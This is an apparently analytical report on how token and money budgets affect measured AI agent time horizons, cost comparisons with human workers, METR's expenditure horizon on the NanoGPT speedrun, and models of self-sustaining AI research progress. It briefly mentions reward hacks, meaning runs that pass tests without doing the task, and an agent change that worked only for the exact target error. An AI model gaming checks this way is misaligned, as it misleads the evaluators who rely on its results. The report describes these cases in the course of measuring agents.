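The effect of a larger budget can differ between kinds of security work. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that success on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, rose with the budget, though unevenly across models. On BOTS v1, a defensive benchmark, extra spending brought no meaningful improvement, and Claude Opus 4.8 got the highest score at a lower cost than some of its rivals. AISI's finding about attack tasks may therefore not apply to an agent that defends a network.

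The plateau also moves over time. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) plots the average score of the ten best models at each level of token use, for successive six-month periods. Returns diminished in every period, but the budget with the highest score grew on most benchmarks. The points on each curve come from different models, so this is weaker evidence than running one model at several budgets. It is consistent with AISI's finding that newer models can use more tokens, and it means a budget that was ample for one generation of models may be too small for the next.

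### Reporting the plateau or the whole curve

In a July note on ways to measure AI ability, METR (2026) considers a single score good enough if performance flattens early as the token budget grows, since any reasonable budget then gives nearly the same result. If performance keeps rising, the score at one budget leaves out too much. METR's own practice amounts to reporting the score at a practical plateau, where the slope of the performance curve falls below a chosen value. The note points out that this score is undefined for a curve that never flattens.

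A plateau shows what a model can do with no limit on tokens. It suits Ngo's definition, which sets no limit on the AI's compute, and it matters to a government worried about a well-funded attacker. But it does not show what an ordinary user would get. Suppose two models both level off at a ten-hour horizon, one after two million tokens and the other after 40 million. A user with a budget of five million tokens would get a much longer horizon from the first.

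A curve would show that difference, and AISI argues for reporting one because a score from a curve that is still rising is only a lower limit on what the model can do. McFadyen and colleagues add that the low end of the curve shows what people with few resources, including those who want to misuse a model, could do with it, while the high end shows what a rich organisation could do. They also recommend comparing generations of models over the same wide range of budgets. Readers often cannot tell which point on the curve a score comes from. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 published sources on benchmark evaluations, and 42 did not state a token budget.

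A curve gives a model's horizon at many budgets, but a trend over time requires a single horizon for each model. AISI's results show that the choice of budget can change the slope of that trend by more than half. Ord noted that the curves of several OpenAI models cross in METR's data, so which of these models does better also depends on the budget.

A reader who has the full curve of time horizon against token budget can find the horizon at 2.5 million tokens, at 50 million, or at the plateau if there is one, but the plateau alone isn't enough to recover the curve. If a report has to give a single horizon, it is most informative to include the token budget and the slope of the curve at that point. For example, a horizon of 14 hours at 50 million tokens would probably rise with a larger budget if the curve is still climbing there, but probably not if it has been flat since 20 million. AISI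 is working on a related idea, the "minimum informative budget", which it would find by checking whether an agent has stopped reaching harder tasks as its tokens increase.

Measuring a curve properly takes a separate run at each budget. Greenblatt's exchange with Ord showed that stopping a long run early does not reveal how an agent would have behaved with a smaller budget. METR's note likewise says that agents and people should ideally know their budgets in advance. Runs with limits of 2.5, 5, 10, 20 and 50 million tokens use at most 87.5 million altogether, only 75% more than the largest run alone. AISI also hopes to forecast results at high budgets from runs with smaller budgets, but how well this works is an open question. Forecasting would be hardest where an agent finishes a necessary step only late in the run and shows little progress before that.

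Evaluators could also let the budget grow with the task. An allowance of two million tokens per human hour, for example, would give a 20-hour task 40 million tokens. If token needs rise roughly in proportion to human time, the AI would no longer run out of tokens first on the longest tasks. Evaluators would still have to choose the rate, which largely determines how much the AI may cost compared with the person.

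## Do AI systems cost less than the people they are compared with?

A token budget is of little use to a manager choosing between an agent and a person, because nobody pays people by the token. Money measures both. The hourly cost of an AI is what it spends on a task divided by the task's human time:

$$\text{hourly cost}=\frac{\text{money spent on the AI}}{\text{human time of the task}}.$$

If running an agent on a task costs $6 and the task takes a person three hours, the agent's hourly cost is $2, no matter how long the agent runs. The cost ratio is this hourly cost divided by the person's hourly cost. For an engineer who costs $120 an hour, the ratio is 1/60, or about 1.7%.

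In METR's first comparison, Kwa and colleagues reported in 2025 that more than 80% of successful agent runs cost less than a tenth of what a human expert would have cost for the same task. This figure excludes failed runs, and the best models at the time had horizons of two hours at most.

Agents have used far more tokens since then. One user told Toby Ord, the philosopher who had debated token budgets with Greenblatt, that a bill of a few hundred dollars a month had grown to a few thousand within a year. A bigger bill doesn't necessarily mean a higher hourly cost, though. A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows tenfold in a year, so the cost of a task at the edge of a model's ability could also grow tenfold without changing the hourly cost. The best agents become more expensive relative to people only if spending per task grows faster than the horizon.

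### Ord's case for rising costs

Ord argued in December 2025 that this might already be happening. He noted that over the seven years of METR's trend, the number of parameters in the models (the values adjusted during training) had grown 4,000-fold, and the number of tokens they generate per task had grown about 100,000-fold. Efficiency gains had offset some of this growth, but hardly anyone had asked how much. If hourly costs were rising, METR's trend would, like Formula 1, show what is possible at great expense.

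Ord first asked METR how much it had spent running the models. METR explained that he couldn't use those figures to answer his question, because it often runs agents well past their plateau and may spend many times more than a given horizon requires. He instead used a chart from METR's evaluation of GPT-5, which plots the time horizons of several models against the money allowed per task. The models' lines climb and then flatten, while the human line climbs steadily because paying a person for an eight-hour task costs about eight times as much as for a one-hour task.

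Both axes are logarithmic, so all points with the same hourly cost *r* lie on a straight line of slope 1:

$$\log h=\log c-\log r,$$

where *h* is the horizon and *c* the money allowed per task. Ord drew, for each model, the line of this kind that just touches its curve. He calls the point of contact the sweet spot, because the model's hourly cost is lowest there. At the sweet spot, 1% more money buys 1% more horizon, and further along the curve it buys less. Ord also marked a saturation point, where it takes 10% more money to lengthen the horizon by 1%. He admitted that this threshold is arbitrary, but it falls roughly where the curves look flat.

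| | Hourly cost at the sweet spot | Hourly cost further along the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | $0.40 | $13 where its plateau begins |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | $0.40 | – |
| GPT-5 | – | $13 at 45 minutes, $120 at 2 hours |
| o3 | $40 | $350 at its full horizon of 1.5 hours |
| Human engineer | $120 | About the same |

For GPT-5, extending the horizon from 45 minutes to two hours raises the allowance per task from about $10 to $240, so the allowance grows nearly 25 times while the horizon less than triples. For o3, the allowance at the full horizon is $525 per task. An engineer would do such a task for $180, and o3 fails at it half the time.

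Ord found that models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, both at the sweet spot and at saturation. He concluded that if this continued, METR's trend would give the date when an ability first exists, but the ability would not be worth paying for until later.

Ord noted that the OpenAI models looked puzzlingly expensive next to those from Anthropic and xAI, and that METR had estimated their costs from the prices of o1, an older, more expensive model. He thought the true costs might be several times lower. If they were five times lower, o3 would cost $8 an hour at its sweet spot and $70 at its full horizon, both less than the engineer. Much of the upward trend would also disappear, because o3 and GPT-5 have long horizons and account for most of the high costs. In replies to readers, Ord called the trend noisy and said the evidence for it was too weak to settle the question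 he was raising.

A reader also doubted that the chart separates the cost of AI itself from the inefficiency of a particular scaffold. If an agent rereads its whole record at every step, each step costs more than the last. If the record grows by 1,000 tokens per step, 100 steps require reading about 5 million tokens and 200 steps about 20 million, so a run twice as long costs about four times as much. A scaffold that summarises old material avoids most of this increase. Ord accepted the point and said he had taken METR's results at face value.

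### What successful runs cost

In 2026 an analyst on the forum LessWrong used METR's records of individual runs to reach the opposite conclusion. The analyst estimated the cost of each run from its token count and the model's listed prices, then divided that by what a person would cost for the same task. For each model, the analyst used tasks that the model had solved and that take people between 0.79 and 1.29 times the model's 50% horizon. For a model with a four-hour horizon, those tasks take people roughly 3 hours 10 minutes to 5 hours 10 minutes.

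For recent frontier models, the median cost ratio of these runs was about 3%, or $3.60 an hour compared with $120 for an engineer. The ratio did not trend upward as horizons grew from minutes to hours, whether the range of tasks was widened or narrowed. It was no higher for longer tasks either. Among successful runs, it fell as tasks got longer, though the analyst suspects this is because agents succeed only at the cheaper long tasks.

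The prices are approximate because METR's data give the total number of tokens in a run but not the split between reading and writing, so the analyst assumed equal shares. This would tend to overstate what agents cost, since they usually read far more than they write and reading is cheaper. At GPT-5.6 Sol's standard rates of $4 per million tokens read and $20 per million written, equal shares average $12 per million, while a run that is 95% reading would average $4.80. The analyst checked the assumption against a few tasks for which METR had recorded exact costs and found it reasonable.

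### The affordable time horizon

The reply also measures how much slower progress would look if nobody were willing to spend more than a small fraction of human cost. It uses the affordable time horizon, which is the longest task length at which an AI has at least a 50% chance of both passing and staying under a set cost ratio.

The calculation uses two fitted curves. The first is METR's usual one, the chance of passing at each task length. The second gives the chance that a run that passed was also cheap enough. Multiplying them gives

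$$P(\text{pass and affordable})=P(\text{pass})\times P(\text{affordable}\mid\text{pass}).$$

A single curve would fit badly because agents pass fewer of the longer tasks, but the ones they do pass are more often within the cost limit. If the limit is 1/32 of human cost, an agent can spend about six cents on a task that takes a $120-an-hour engineer one minute, and it may use that up just by reading its instructions. It can spend $15 on a task that takes the same engineer four hours.

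The agent in the earlier worked example passes a task of *t* hours with probability 4/(4 + *t*), which gives it a four-hour horizon. If 90% of its passes are affordable at every task length, its affordable horizon is the *t* at which 0.9 × 4/(4 + *t*) equals one half, which is 3.2 hours. If 70% are affordable, it falls to 1.6 hours. If fewer than half are affordable, the agent has no affordable horizon and cannot be included in the comparison.

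For models released after 2024, the affordable horizon doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, both with no spending limit and with limits of 1/4, 1/8 or 1/32 of human cost. The 80% horizon doubled every 2.8 to 3.1 months. A spending limit therefore seems to delay progress by a fixed amount. For example, if a limit halves every horizon and horizons double every three months, affordable AI stays three months behind the best AI.

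The stricter cost limits exclude the expensive models, so their trend lines are based on fewer and different models than the unrestricted one. These trend lines show that some developer has always had a cheap model not far behind the most capable ones, but not that every model stays cheap as it improves.

### Ten dollars or $1.29

The two analyses give different costs for GPT-5. In the run data, it passes tasks of one to two hours at a median cost of $1.29, or 86 cents an hour for a typical task of 1.5 hours. If we read its cost from a chart like METR's, as Ord did, its horizon reaches that range only with a budget of more than $10 per task. At a horizon of 1.6 hours, a $10 budget is $6.25 an hour.

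The difference arises because a horizon comes from a curve fitted to tasks of every length. For example, an agent might cost exactly $2 per human hour on every task it can do and have a four-hour horizon with no spending limit. With a limit of $8 per task, it can afford tasks of up to four hours and fails every longer one. Those extra failures lower the fitted curve, so the measured horizon is below four hours. If the horizon returns to about four hours only when the limit reaches $32, enough for a 16-hour task, Ord's method divides $32 by four and gets $8 per human hour, even though the agent never spent more than $2 per human hour.

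The analyst found this effect in METR's updated figures for GPT-5. Once the budget passed $10, the model's horizon rose from about two hours to a plateau near 3.5, mostly because of successes on tasks of 4 to 16 hours. Ord's method thus divides the cost of long tasks by the length of a shorter one. Across models, it gave hourly costs 9 to 64 times the median for successful runs near the horizon, and an error that varies this much can create or hide a trend.

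This criticism is correct, and using the right prices weakens Ord's conclusion further. His method gives costs of $5 to $59 an hour across all the models when it uses each model's listed price instead of o1's. On either calculation, the models in METR's data cost less than a $120-an-hour engineer. Ord commented on a draft of the reply, and he had already told his readers that he had seen only part of METR's data.

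The 3% figure has a different weakness, because it covers only successful runs. At a model's 50% horizon about half the runs fail, and the successful half probably includes most of the easy, cheap tasks. We don't know what the other tasks would have cost, because we can't tell from a failed run how many tokens would have been enough. Kinniment and colleagues found in METR's November 2026 update that agents do somewhat worse on costlier tasks, so a sample of successes contains a smaller share of costly tasks than the full suite.

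The analyst acknowledges this selection and relies on the trend more than on the level. If every model succeeds mainly at its cheaper tasks, all the ratios are too low by a similar factor and the trend is still flat. That is plausible, but the argument fails if the selection is stronger for newer models than for older ones. The ratios at the 80% horizon provide some protection against this problem because far fewer runs are missing there. At that horizon, the models still cost less than humans and the ratios show no upward trend, although o1 and o1-preview were noticeably more expensive there.

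Both analyses also rely on METR's scaffolds, which differ between models. METR set them up to solve tasks, with little concern for cost, so a firm that tuned its agents to save money might pay less than either analysis suggests.

### Paying for failures

An employer pays for failed runs too. When the analyst included them, the median cost ratio rose for o1-preview, o1 and o3, whose failed runs are also expensive, and hardly changed for most other models.

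A median can hide expensive runs, however. If nine runs cost $1 each and a tenth costs $50, the median is $1, but the average, which determines the total bill, is $5.90. A pessimistic calculation for GPT-5 would assume that every failed run uses its entire $10 budget. If each run has a 50% chance of success and attempts are independent, there is on average one failure before each success. A finished task then costs an average of $11.29, made up of $10 for the failure and $1.29 for the success. An engineer would charge $180 for the same hour and a half of work, so the agent would still cost only about 6% as much.

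The weak part of that calculation is its assumption that attempts are independent, because a model fails some tasks every time. Someone who needs all the work done has to pay a person full price for those tasks.

Suppose that an agent, like GPT-5 near its horizon, always passes a third of the tasks, never passes another third, and has a 50% chance per attempt on the rest. Each attempt costs 3% of what a person would cost, and a person takes over after a set number of failures. The table gives the average cost per completed task as a share of the cost of having people do every task.

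| Attempts before a person takes over | If checking is free | If checking each attempt takes 10% of the human time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 63% |
| 2 | 46% | 61% |
| 5 | 42% | 69% |

An agent with a 3% cost ratio might cut the cost of a set of tasks at its 50% horizon by about half. Nearly all the remaining cost is human labour on the tasks the agent failed, so making the agent free would save only a few more percentage points. A firm does much better if it can tell in advance which tasks the agent will pass, a possibility the analyst mentions but calls speculative.

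METR's human baseliners also failed about half the time outside the very short tasks, yet the human cost in these ratios covers only a successful attempt. If failed attempts took as long as successful ones, the cost of a success would nearly double for people too. That adjustment probably overstates the human cost, because some of the baseliners' failures had little to do with the task, and a company's own staff should fail less often.

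### Paying for the checks

Retrying a failed run is possible only if someone knows that it failed. METR's tasks come with automatic tests, but most office work does not. If *a* is the agent's cost per attempt and *v* the cost of checking it, both as shares of human cost, and each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, then the average cost of a correct result is

$$\frac{a+v}{p}.$$

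If each attempt by an agent costs 3% of what a person would charge for the task, and half the attempts succeed, each success costs 6% of the human price when a program does the checking. If a person needs 30 minutes to check each attempt at a five-hour task, checking adds 10% of the human price per attempt, and the cost of a success rises to 26%. The agent stays cheaper than the person as long as the cost of an attempt plus its check, as a percentage of the human price, is lower than the success rate. Checking can therefore take up to 47% of the time a person would need for the task if the success rate is 50%, but only 7% if it is 10%.

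How long it takes to check a piece of work has little to do with how long the work took. Confirming that a program runs ten times faster may take a minute, even if speeding it up took a week. Deciding whether a legal memo has missed an important case may take almost as long as writing the memo.

Even automatic tests need some human supervision. METR checks its agents' runs for reward hacks, ways of passing the test without doing the task. It flags suspicious runs using language models, keyword searches and manual inspection, and several people then review them. Evaluating one model takes about 1,000 runs, which could in theory finish in a day, but the whole process typically takes one to two weeks, partly because of broken software and faulty tasks. METR has also found that agents do substantially worse when it judges their work as a whole than when it relies on automatic scoring. Some of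 the cheap successes in the cost data would therefore need repairs before anyone could use them, and the cost ratio leaves out the cost of those repairs.

The ratio also requires a defined point at which the task is finished, which open-ended work lacks. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reported that METR has proposed a measure for such work called the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which an AI and people achieve the same improvement.

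### Cheaper than whom?

A cost ratio depends as much on the person as on the AI. If an agent costs $3.60 for work that takes a person an hour, the ratio is 3% against an engineer who costs $120 an hour and 12% against an equally good engineer who costs $30.

Workers' familiarity with the work can affect the cost comparison more than their hourly pay does. On METR's own code, maintainers were 5 to 18 times as fast as contractors. If that were true everywhere, an agent that costs 3% as much as a contractor would cost 15% to 54% as much as a maintainer with the same hourly pay. If half the agent's runs failed and had to be repeated, it would cost 30% to 108% as much, not counting the cost of checking its work.

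The 3% figure applies to a firm that would otherwise hire a freelancer to work on unfamiliar code, but it greatly overstates the agent's cost advantage if the firm already employs the person who wrote the code. A maintainer can also check a repair much faster than an outsider, so a team might save the most by having an agent do the work and the maintainer review it.

### How quickly prices fall

Even an agent that costs more than a person may not do so for long. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, an AI that costs *R* times as much as a person reaches the same price after

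$$\frac{\log R}{\log 13}\ \text{years}.$$

An AI that costs 100 times as much as a person would take about 1.8 years to fall to the person's cost, and one that costs ten times as much would take about eleven months. If Ord's worst figure, $350 an hour for o3, were right, the same ability would cost $120 an hour after five months.

Ord's distinction between what is possible and what is practical would still matter during the wait. If horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow about sixtyfold in 1.8 years, so someone who bought only AI that was cheaper than people would be far behind someone who could pay for the best. An attacker with a large budget, or a company racing to build the next model, may not wait for the cost to fall.

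The 13-fold rate may not hold for long tasks. In Epoch AI's example, the cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science questions fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in less than 18 months. That is a fall of more than 80-fold a year, so the rate evidently varies widely between tests. A week-long programming task involves thousands of steps and a lot of rereading, and its cost depends on how efficiently the agent works as well as on the price of a token. If the cost of long tasks fell only threefold a year, a hundredfold gap would take 4.2 years to close.

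Listed prices can also change for commercial reasons. Any company with suitable computers can offer an open-weight model, one whose parameters are free to download, so competition keeps its price close to the cost of running it. A developer that doesn't release its model's parameters can cut the price to win customers, or keep it high while it has no serious rival.

Lower token prices make less difference on tasks far beyond an agent's horizon. Another reader of Ord's essay pointed out that if an agent has the same risk of a fatal mistake in every stretch of a task, its chance of finishing shrinks exponentially with the task's length. The number of attempts per success then grows exponentially, while the human cost grows only in proportion to length. Beyond some length people are cheaper, and lower token prices barely increase that length. Ord agreed about the mechanism but noted that a reanalysis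 by Gus Hamilton had found that the risk falls as a task goes on, which makes repeated attempts more likely to succeed. Ord suggested that the cost of human checking might then make them too expensive.

A short calculation supports him. The two models of risk both have the form

$$p(t)=2^{-(t/h)^k},$$

where *h* is the 50% horizon. Constant risk corresponds to *k* = 1 and Hamilton's estimate to *k* = 0.6. A third possibility is the logistic curve from the earlier example, *p* = *h*/(*h* + *t*), which falls more slowly still. In each case, the longest task on which the agent is worth using is the one where (*a* + *v*)/*p* reaches 1. The table gives that length in multiples of the agent's horizon, for an agent that costs 3% of human cost per attempt and for the same agent after a 13-fold fall in token prices.

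| How success declines with length | Free checking, today's price | Free checking, 13 times cheaper | Checking at 10% of human time, today's price | Checking at 10%, 13 times cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant risk | 5 | 9 | 2.9 | 3.3 |
| Hamilton's falling risk | 15 | 37 | 6.0 | 7.3 |
| Logistic curve | 32 | 432 | 6.7 | 8.8 |

These figures are upper limits because they assume independent attempts, and the larger ones extend the curves far beyond any data. If checking is free, the answer depends almost entirely on how success declines at task lengths nobody has measured. If a person must spend a tenth of the task's human time checking each attempt, a year of price cuts extends the agent's useful range by less than a third on any of the three curves.

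## What happens when people and AI get the same amount of money?

Open-ended work, such as making a program faster, has no finished result to base a cost ratio on. An evaluator can instead give people and the AI the same budget and compare what they achieve.

### Where the two curves cross

In July 2026, METR proposed a measure based on this comparison, the expenditure horizon. To find it, an evaluator plots improvement against money spent, with one curve for people and one for the agent. As in RE-Bench, agents tend to lead at first and people tend to overtake them as the budget grows. The expenditure horizon is the budget at which the two curves cross, beyond which people achieve more than the agent for the same money.

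Suppose people make a program 1% faster for every $2,500 they cost. An agent makes it 0.8% faster with its first $500, but has reached only 1.2% by the time it has spent $3,000. People would also reach 1.2% with $3,000, so the agent's expenditure horizon is $3,000. In a note on ways to measure ability, METR writes this as

$$\sup\{x\ge 0 : s_A(x)\ge s_H(x)\},$$

the upper limit of the budgets *x* at which the agent's score *s<sub>A</sub>* is at least as high as the human score *s<sub>H</sub>*.

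METR designed the expenditure horizon to fix two problems with the time horizon. The time horizon scores each run as pass or fail, so an agent that just misses the target gets the same score as one that achieves nothing. A graded score contains more information, so an evaluator needs fewer runs to tell two models apart. The time horizon also doesn't fully specify what resources the agent or the person may use, including tokens, computing time for experiments, calendar time and chances to test a solution. METR thinks this matters little while agents stop improving at budgets far below human cost, but a lot once they are still improving at budgets similar to a person's pay. The expenditure horizon converts these resources into dollars and compares agents with people at every budget, so evaluators don't have to choose a budget in advance.

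### The NanoGPT speedrun

METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contestants must reduce the model's prediction error on unseen web text to a fixed level, using eight Nvidia H100 chips. The model has 124 million parameters, far fewer than a commercial one, but METR notes that some of the contest's ideas have spread. For example, the developers of Kimi K2 adopted its Muon optimizer, a method for adjusting a model's parameters during training. Between May 2024 and April 2026, 82 records cut the training time from 45 minutes to less than a minute and a half.

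To draw the human curve, METR estimated the cost of a 1% gain made by people. Two of the most prolific contributors recalled spending 142 hours on six records that together gained 9.8%, or about 14 hours per 1%. METR also had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the effort behind every record from the code and the discussion around it, which came to about 10 hours per 1%. These estimates were too low for the six records the contributors had described, so METR scaled them up by 58%, to about 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour, the cost is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

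The contributors spent most of their time on ideas that failed. Each spent between $3,000 and $4,000 on computing for all their records, or about $280 per record. METR left out the computing cost because it was small compared with the roughly $3,600 of labour per record.

METR then gave six models up to $10,000 each, over five days, to improve on record 78 from March 2026. Each agent had 32 H100 chips for experiments. In most runs these experiments made up 70 to 90% of the cost, so a token budget would have covered only the remaining 10 to 30%.

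The horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR tested their final programs again. Training times vary randomly, so an agent that tries hundreds of variants will find some that look faster by luck. METR reran each apparent improvement at least 40 times. After this check, four models had horizons of $600 or more. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and had a horizon of $2,300, while Claude Opus 4.8 gained about 1.5% and had a horizon of $3,300. People would gain 4% for $10,000 at METR's estimated rate.

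The contest's maintainer would accept changes worth about 60% of Opus 4.8's improvement and half of GPT-5.5's. One of the rejected changes stops updating part of the network when the error is within about 0.001 of the target, which works only for that exact target. The maintainer liked GPT-5.5's faster way of loading the training data, but described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs".

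METR suspects that its agents ran experiments wastefully, but cheaper experiments would hardly have changed the result. Even if Opus 4.8 had reached its full 1.5% for free, people could have matched it for $3,750, so its horizon would have risen by only $450. It would have had to find more improvements to get a much higher horizon.

### Why running the agent twice doesn't double the gain

If an agent beats people with a budget of $1,000, a second run usually won't produce the same gain again. Cunningham and Shetty (2026) explain why in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* by comparing possible improvements to apples on a tree. People can reach every apple, but the agent is a short robot that can reach only the lower ones. It picks those quickly and cheaply, and then has almost nothing left to pick.

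If a share λ of the apples is within the agent's reach, the share still on the tree is

$$\lambda e^{-r_H x_H-r_A x_A}+(1-\lambda)e^{-r_H x_H},$$

where *x<sub>H</sub>* and *x<sub>A</sub>* are the amounts spent on people and on the agent, and *r<sub>H</sub>* and *r<sub>A</sub>* are the rates at which they find apples. The first term covers the low apples, which both can pick. The second covers the high ones, so it contains no spending on the agent.

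For example, suppose the agent can reach 30% of the apples. The agent finds 63% of the remaining low apples for each $1,000 spent on it (*r<sub>A</sub>* = 1), while people find 9.5% of all the remaining apples for each $1,000 spent on them (*r<sub>H</sub>* = 0.1).

| Budget | Agent only | People only | Agent first, then people |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 19% | 10% | 19% |
| $2,000 | 26% | 18% | 27% |
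| $4,000 | 29% | 33% | 40% |
| $8,000 | 30% | 55% | 60% |

The agent picks 26% of the apples with the first $2,000 and less than 4% with the next $2,000. Its expenditure horizon, the amount at which the second and third columns would be equal, is about $3,400.

However, a buyer who can use both should switch to people long before that point. The agent stops being the better use of the next dollar after

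$$\bar x_A=\frac{1}{r_A}\ln\frac{\lambda\,(r_A-r_H)}{(1-\lambda)\,r_H},$$

which is $1,350 in this example. The last column follows that rule. By then, the agent has picked what people would have charged about $2,510 to pick, a saving of $1,160. The saving stays the same however much the buyer goes on to spend on people, and it is only a third of the expenditure horizon. METR considers this saving a somewhat better guide to an agent's economic value, but finds the expenditure horizon easier to explain and to estimate.

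In the model, a new agent also causes a one-time jump in progress. Once the agent has solved the easier problems, people continue at the same proportional rate as before, until a better agent can solve harder ones. Most earlier models of AI research instead assume that better AI speeds up progress permanently.

An agent's expenditure horizon, unlike a task's human time, therefore depends on who has already worked on the problem. Four of the contest's records up to March 2026 credit an AI agent alongside a person. One of those agents, Station, found that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting, a bug that people had missed for months. METR's agents started from a version that included this earlier work, so their horizons were probably shorter than they would have been on code that only people had improved.

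In spring 2026, Cunningham and Shetty loosely estimated that agents could advance well-studied optimization problems by the equivalent of a week to a month of professional work. Opus 4.8's gain on NanoGPT was smaller, equivalent to about 24 hours of work (three working days) at 16 hours per 1%.

Newer models can find more of the available improvements. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, from August 2026, describes 153 runs by 18 models on a related version of the contest that counts training steps instead of seconds. Claude Fable 5 closed 82% of the gap between the starting point and the human record, compared with 39% for Opus 4.8 and 8% for GPT-5.5. No run produced a fundamentally new method, and the winning ideas all resembled published ones. The agents also started well behind the human record, where many easy improvements were still available.

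In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two agents used about 14,000 chip-hours and 10,000 training runs, and the better one beat the human record of 2,990 steps by 2%. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, the experiments would cost about $42,000, excluding tokens. Nobody has estimated what people would have charged for the same gain, so these results do not give an expenditure horizon.

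### How far to trust the crossing point

The human cost is the weakest part of METR's estimate. It leaves out the published research that contributors built on, as well as time spent thinking about the contest in general. METR's interview notes put one contributor's background thinking at about 500 hours in a year. Spread over that person's 18 records, it adds 28 hours to each, more than the 24 hours that the two contributors reported on average for the six records. METR also tested two other assumptions:

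| Assumed human cost of a 1% gain | Opus 4.8's horizon | GPT-5.5's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

A tenfold change in the human cost changes Opus 4.8's horizon 120-fold. METR argues that the improvement at the crossing point should be more stable than the budget, but this is only partly true here. For Opus 4.8, that improvement (the horizon divided by the assumed human cost) is 1.3% at the middle cost and 1.4% at the highest, but only 0.12% at the lowest. If human labor is cheap, the agent falls behind almost immediately, before it has made most of its improvements.

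Training on the contest could also distort the result, most likely by making an agent look better than it would be on a new problem. When METR started earlier runs from a November 2024 record, Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements" and named ones that people had made later, so METR excluded those runs. The main test started from a late enough record that none of the models showed knowledge of later ones, but OpenAI and Anthropic have not disclosed whether they train on the contest. A newer starting point is less likely to be in the training data, but it may already contain other agents' work.

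The method works best when progress is fairly smooth. In the speedrun, the cost to people of a 1% gain stayed about the same while training time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5. If a field advances through a breakthrough every few years, neither curve has a reliable slope, and a $10,000 run will usually show no progress.

The measure also becomes unstable as agents approach the human rate of progress. Suppose people spend $2,500 for each 1% of improvement, while an agent gains 1% immediately and then improves at 90% of the human rate. People catch up after $25,000. If the agent improves at 99% of the human rate, they catch up only after $250,000. If it matches or exceeds the human rate, they never catch up, and the expenditure horizon has no finite value. Past that point, the measure would not distinguish an agent slightly cheaper than people from one a hundred times cheaper, though a cost ratio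 at a fixed level of improvement still would.

METR's results also apply only to agents working alone. People who use AI well should do better than either people or agents by themselves, though METR found earlier that AI help can make people less productive. The low horizons also describe an earlier generation of agents. The Decoder pointed out that METR did not test several models released around the time of its study, including Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5.

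### A share of the available compute

A budget in money measures what one buyer has to pay, but not how many buyers could do the same thing at once. An allowance set as a share of the world's compute, which Ngo suggested in *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, does measure this, even if the share is as small as he expected.

If a task uses a share *s* of the available compute while it runs, at most 1/*s* copies can run at the same time. A large company could probably afford a research project that needs a millionth of the world's compute, but no more than a million such projects could run at once, even if everyone stopped using AI for anything else. If research received 1% of the world's compute, the limit would be 10,000.

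If each copy of an AI uses a share *s* of the available compute and works *v* times as fast as a person, the copies can together do the work of at most *v*/*s* people. There can therefore be too little compute for AI to replace a whole profession, even when the share needed for a single task is negligible.

The same calculation applies within a company. Each agent in METR's test had 32 chips for its experiments. A company with 100,000 such chips could run at most 3,125 of these agents at once, and fewer if it set some chips aside to run the models.

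An allowance set as a share of the world's compute doesn't depend on prices. If a developer halves its price per token, the agent becomes cheaper, but the number of copies that can run stays the same. However, the world's total compute keeps changing. If it doubles, every task needs half the share, so a system that was over a fixed limit could meet it a year later without any improvement. The total is also hard to measure, since companies do not publish full lists of their chips.

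### Two conditions for self-sustaining progress

The number of copies matters especially when AI does AI research, because the results can improve the next generation of AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, asks when this feedback could keep progress accelerating even if the number of chips and human researchers stayed fixed. He models improvements in capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, separately from improvements in efficiency, the amount of research it produces per unit of compute on those tasks.

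Each kind of improvement sets a limit on total research capacity *R*:

$$R\le L+X \qquad\text{and}\qquad R\le\frac{L}{(1-\alpha)^{1/(1-\sigma)}}.$$

Here *L* is the number of human researchers, *X* is the AI labour that the compute supplies (also counted in researchers), α is the share of tasks that AI can do, and σ measures how easily more work on one task can make up for less on another. Tadepalli's baseline for σ is 0.61.

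Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers and enough compute for the equivalent of 2,000 more. Its total labour limits it to the equivalent of 3,000 researchers. If AI can do half the tasks, people still have to do the other half, which sets a second limit of about 5,900. Raising AI's share to 90% lifts the second limit to about 366,000, but the company still can't exceed 3,000 because its compute supplies no more labour than before and now has to cover more tasks. If the company instead gained unlimited AI labour while AI could do only half the tasks, it would be limited to about 5,900.

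Progress can sustain itself only if both capability and efficiency improve fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Tadepalli expresses each as a return, which has to be above 1. For efficiency, the return is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, and his baseline is only 1.07.

For capability, the return measures how quickly the second limit rises. Tadepalli's baseline of 3.45 comes from METR's time horizon, which had doubled every 131 days since 2023. He calculates from the lengths of METR's tasks that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. He attributes 46% of the growth in horizons to better software and the rest to more compute, and counts only the software part.

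These inputs are uncertain, so he ran 200,000 simulations with different values:

| Result | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both returns above 1, so acceleration sustains itself | 49% |
| Only the capability return above 1 | 37% |
| Only the efficiency return above 1 | 7% |
| Neither above 1 | 7% |

Tadepalli warns that the data are too poor to treat 49% as the probability of such an acceleration. He is more confident that efficiency, which had the lower return in 80% of simulations, is usually the bottleneck. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, while knowing the true growth rate of time horizons would remove almost none.

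METR's more recent doubling time of 3.6 months would raise the baseline capability return to about 4.1 but leave the efficiency return at 1.07. In this model, the trend people most often cite as evidence that AI is accelerating has little effect on whether the acceleration can sustain itself.

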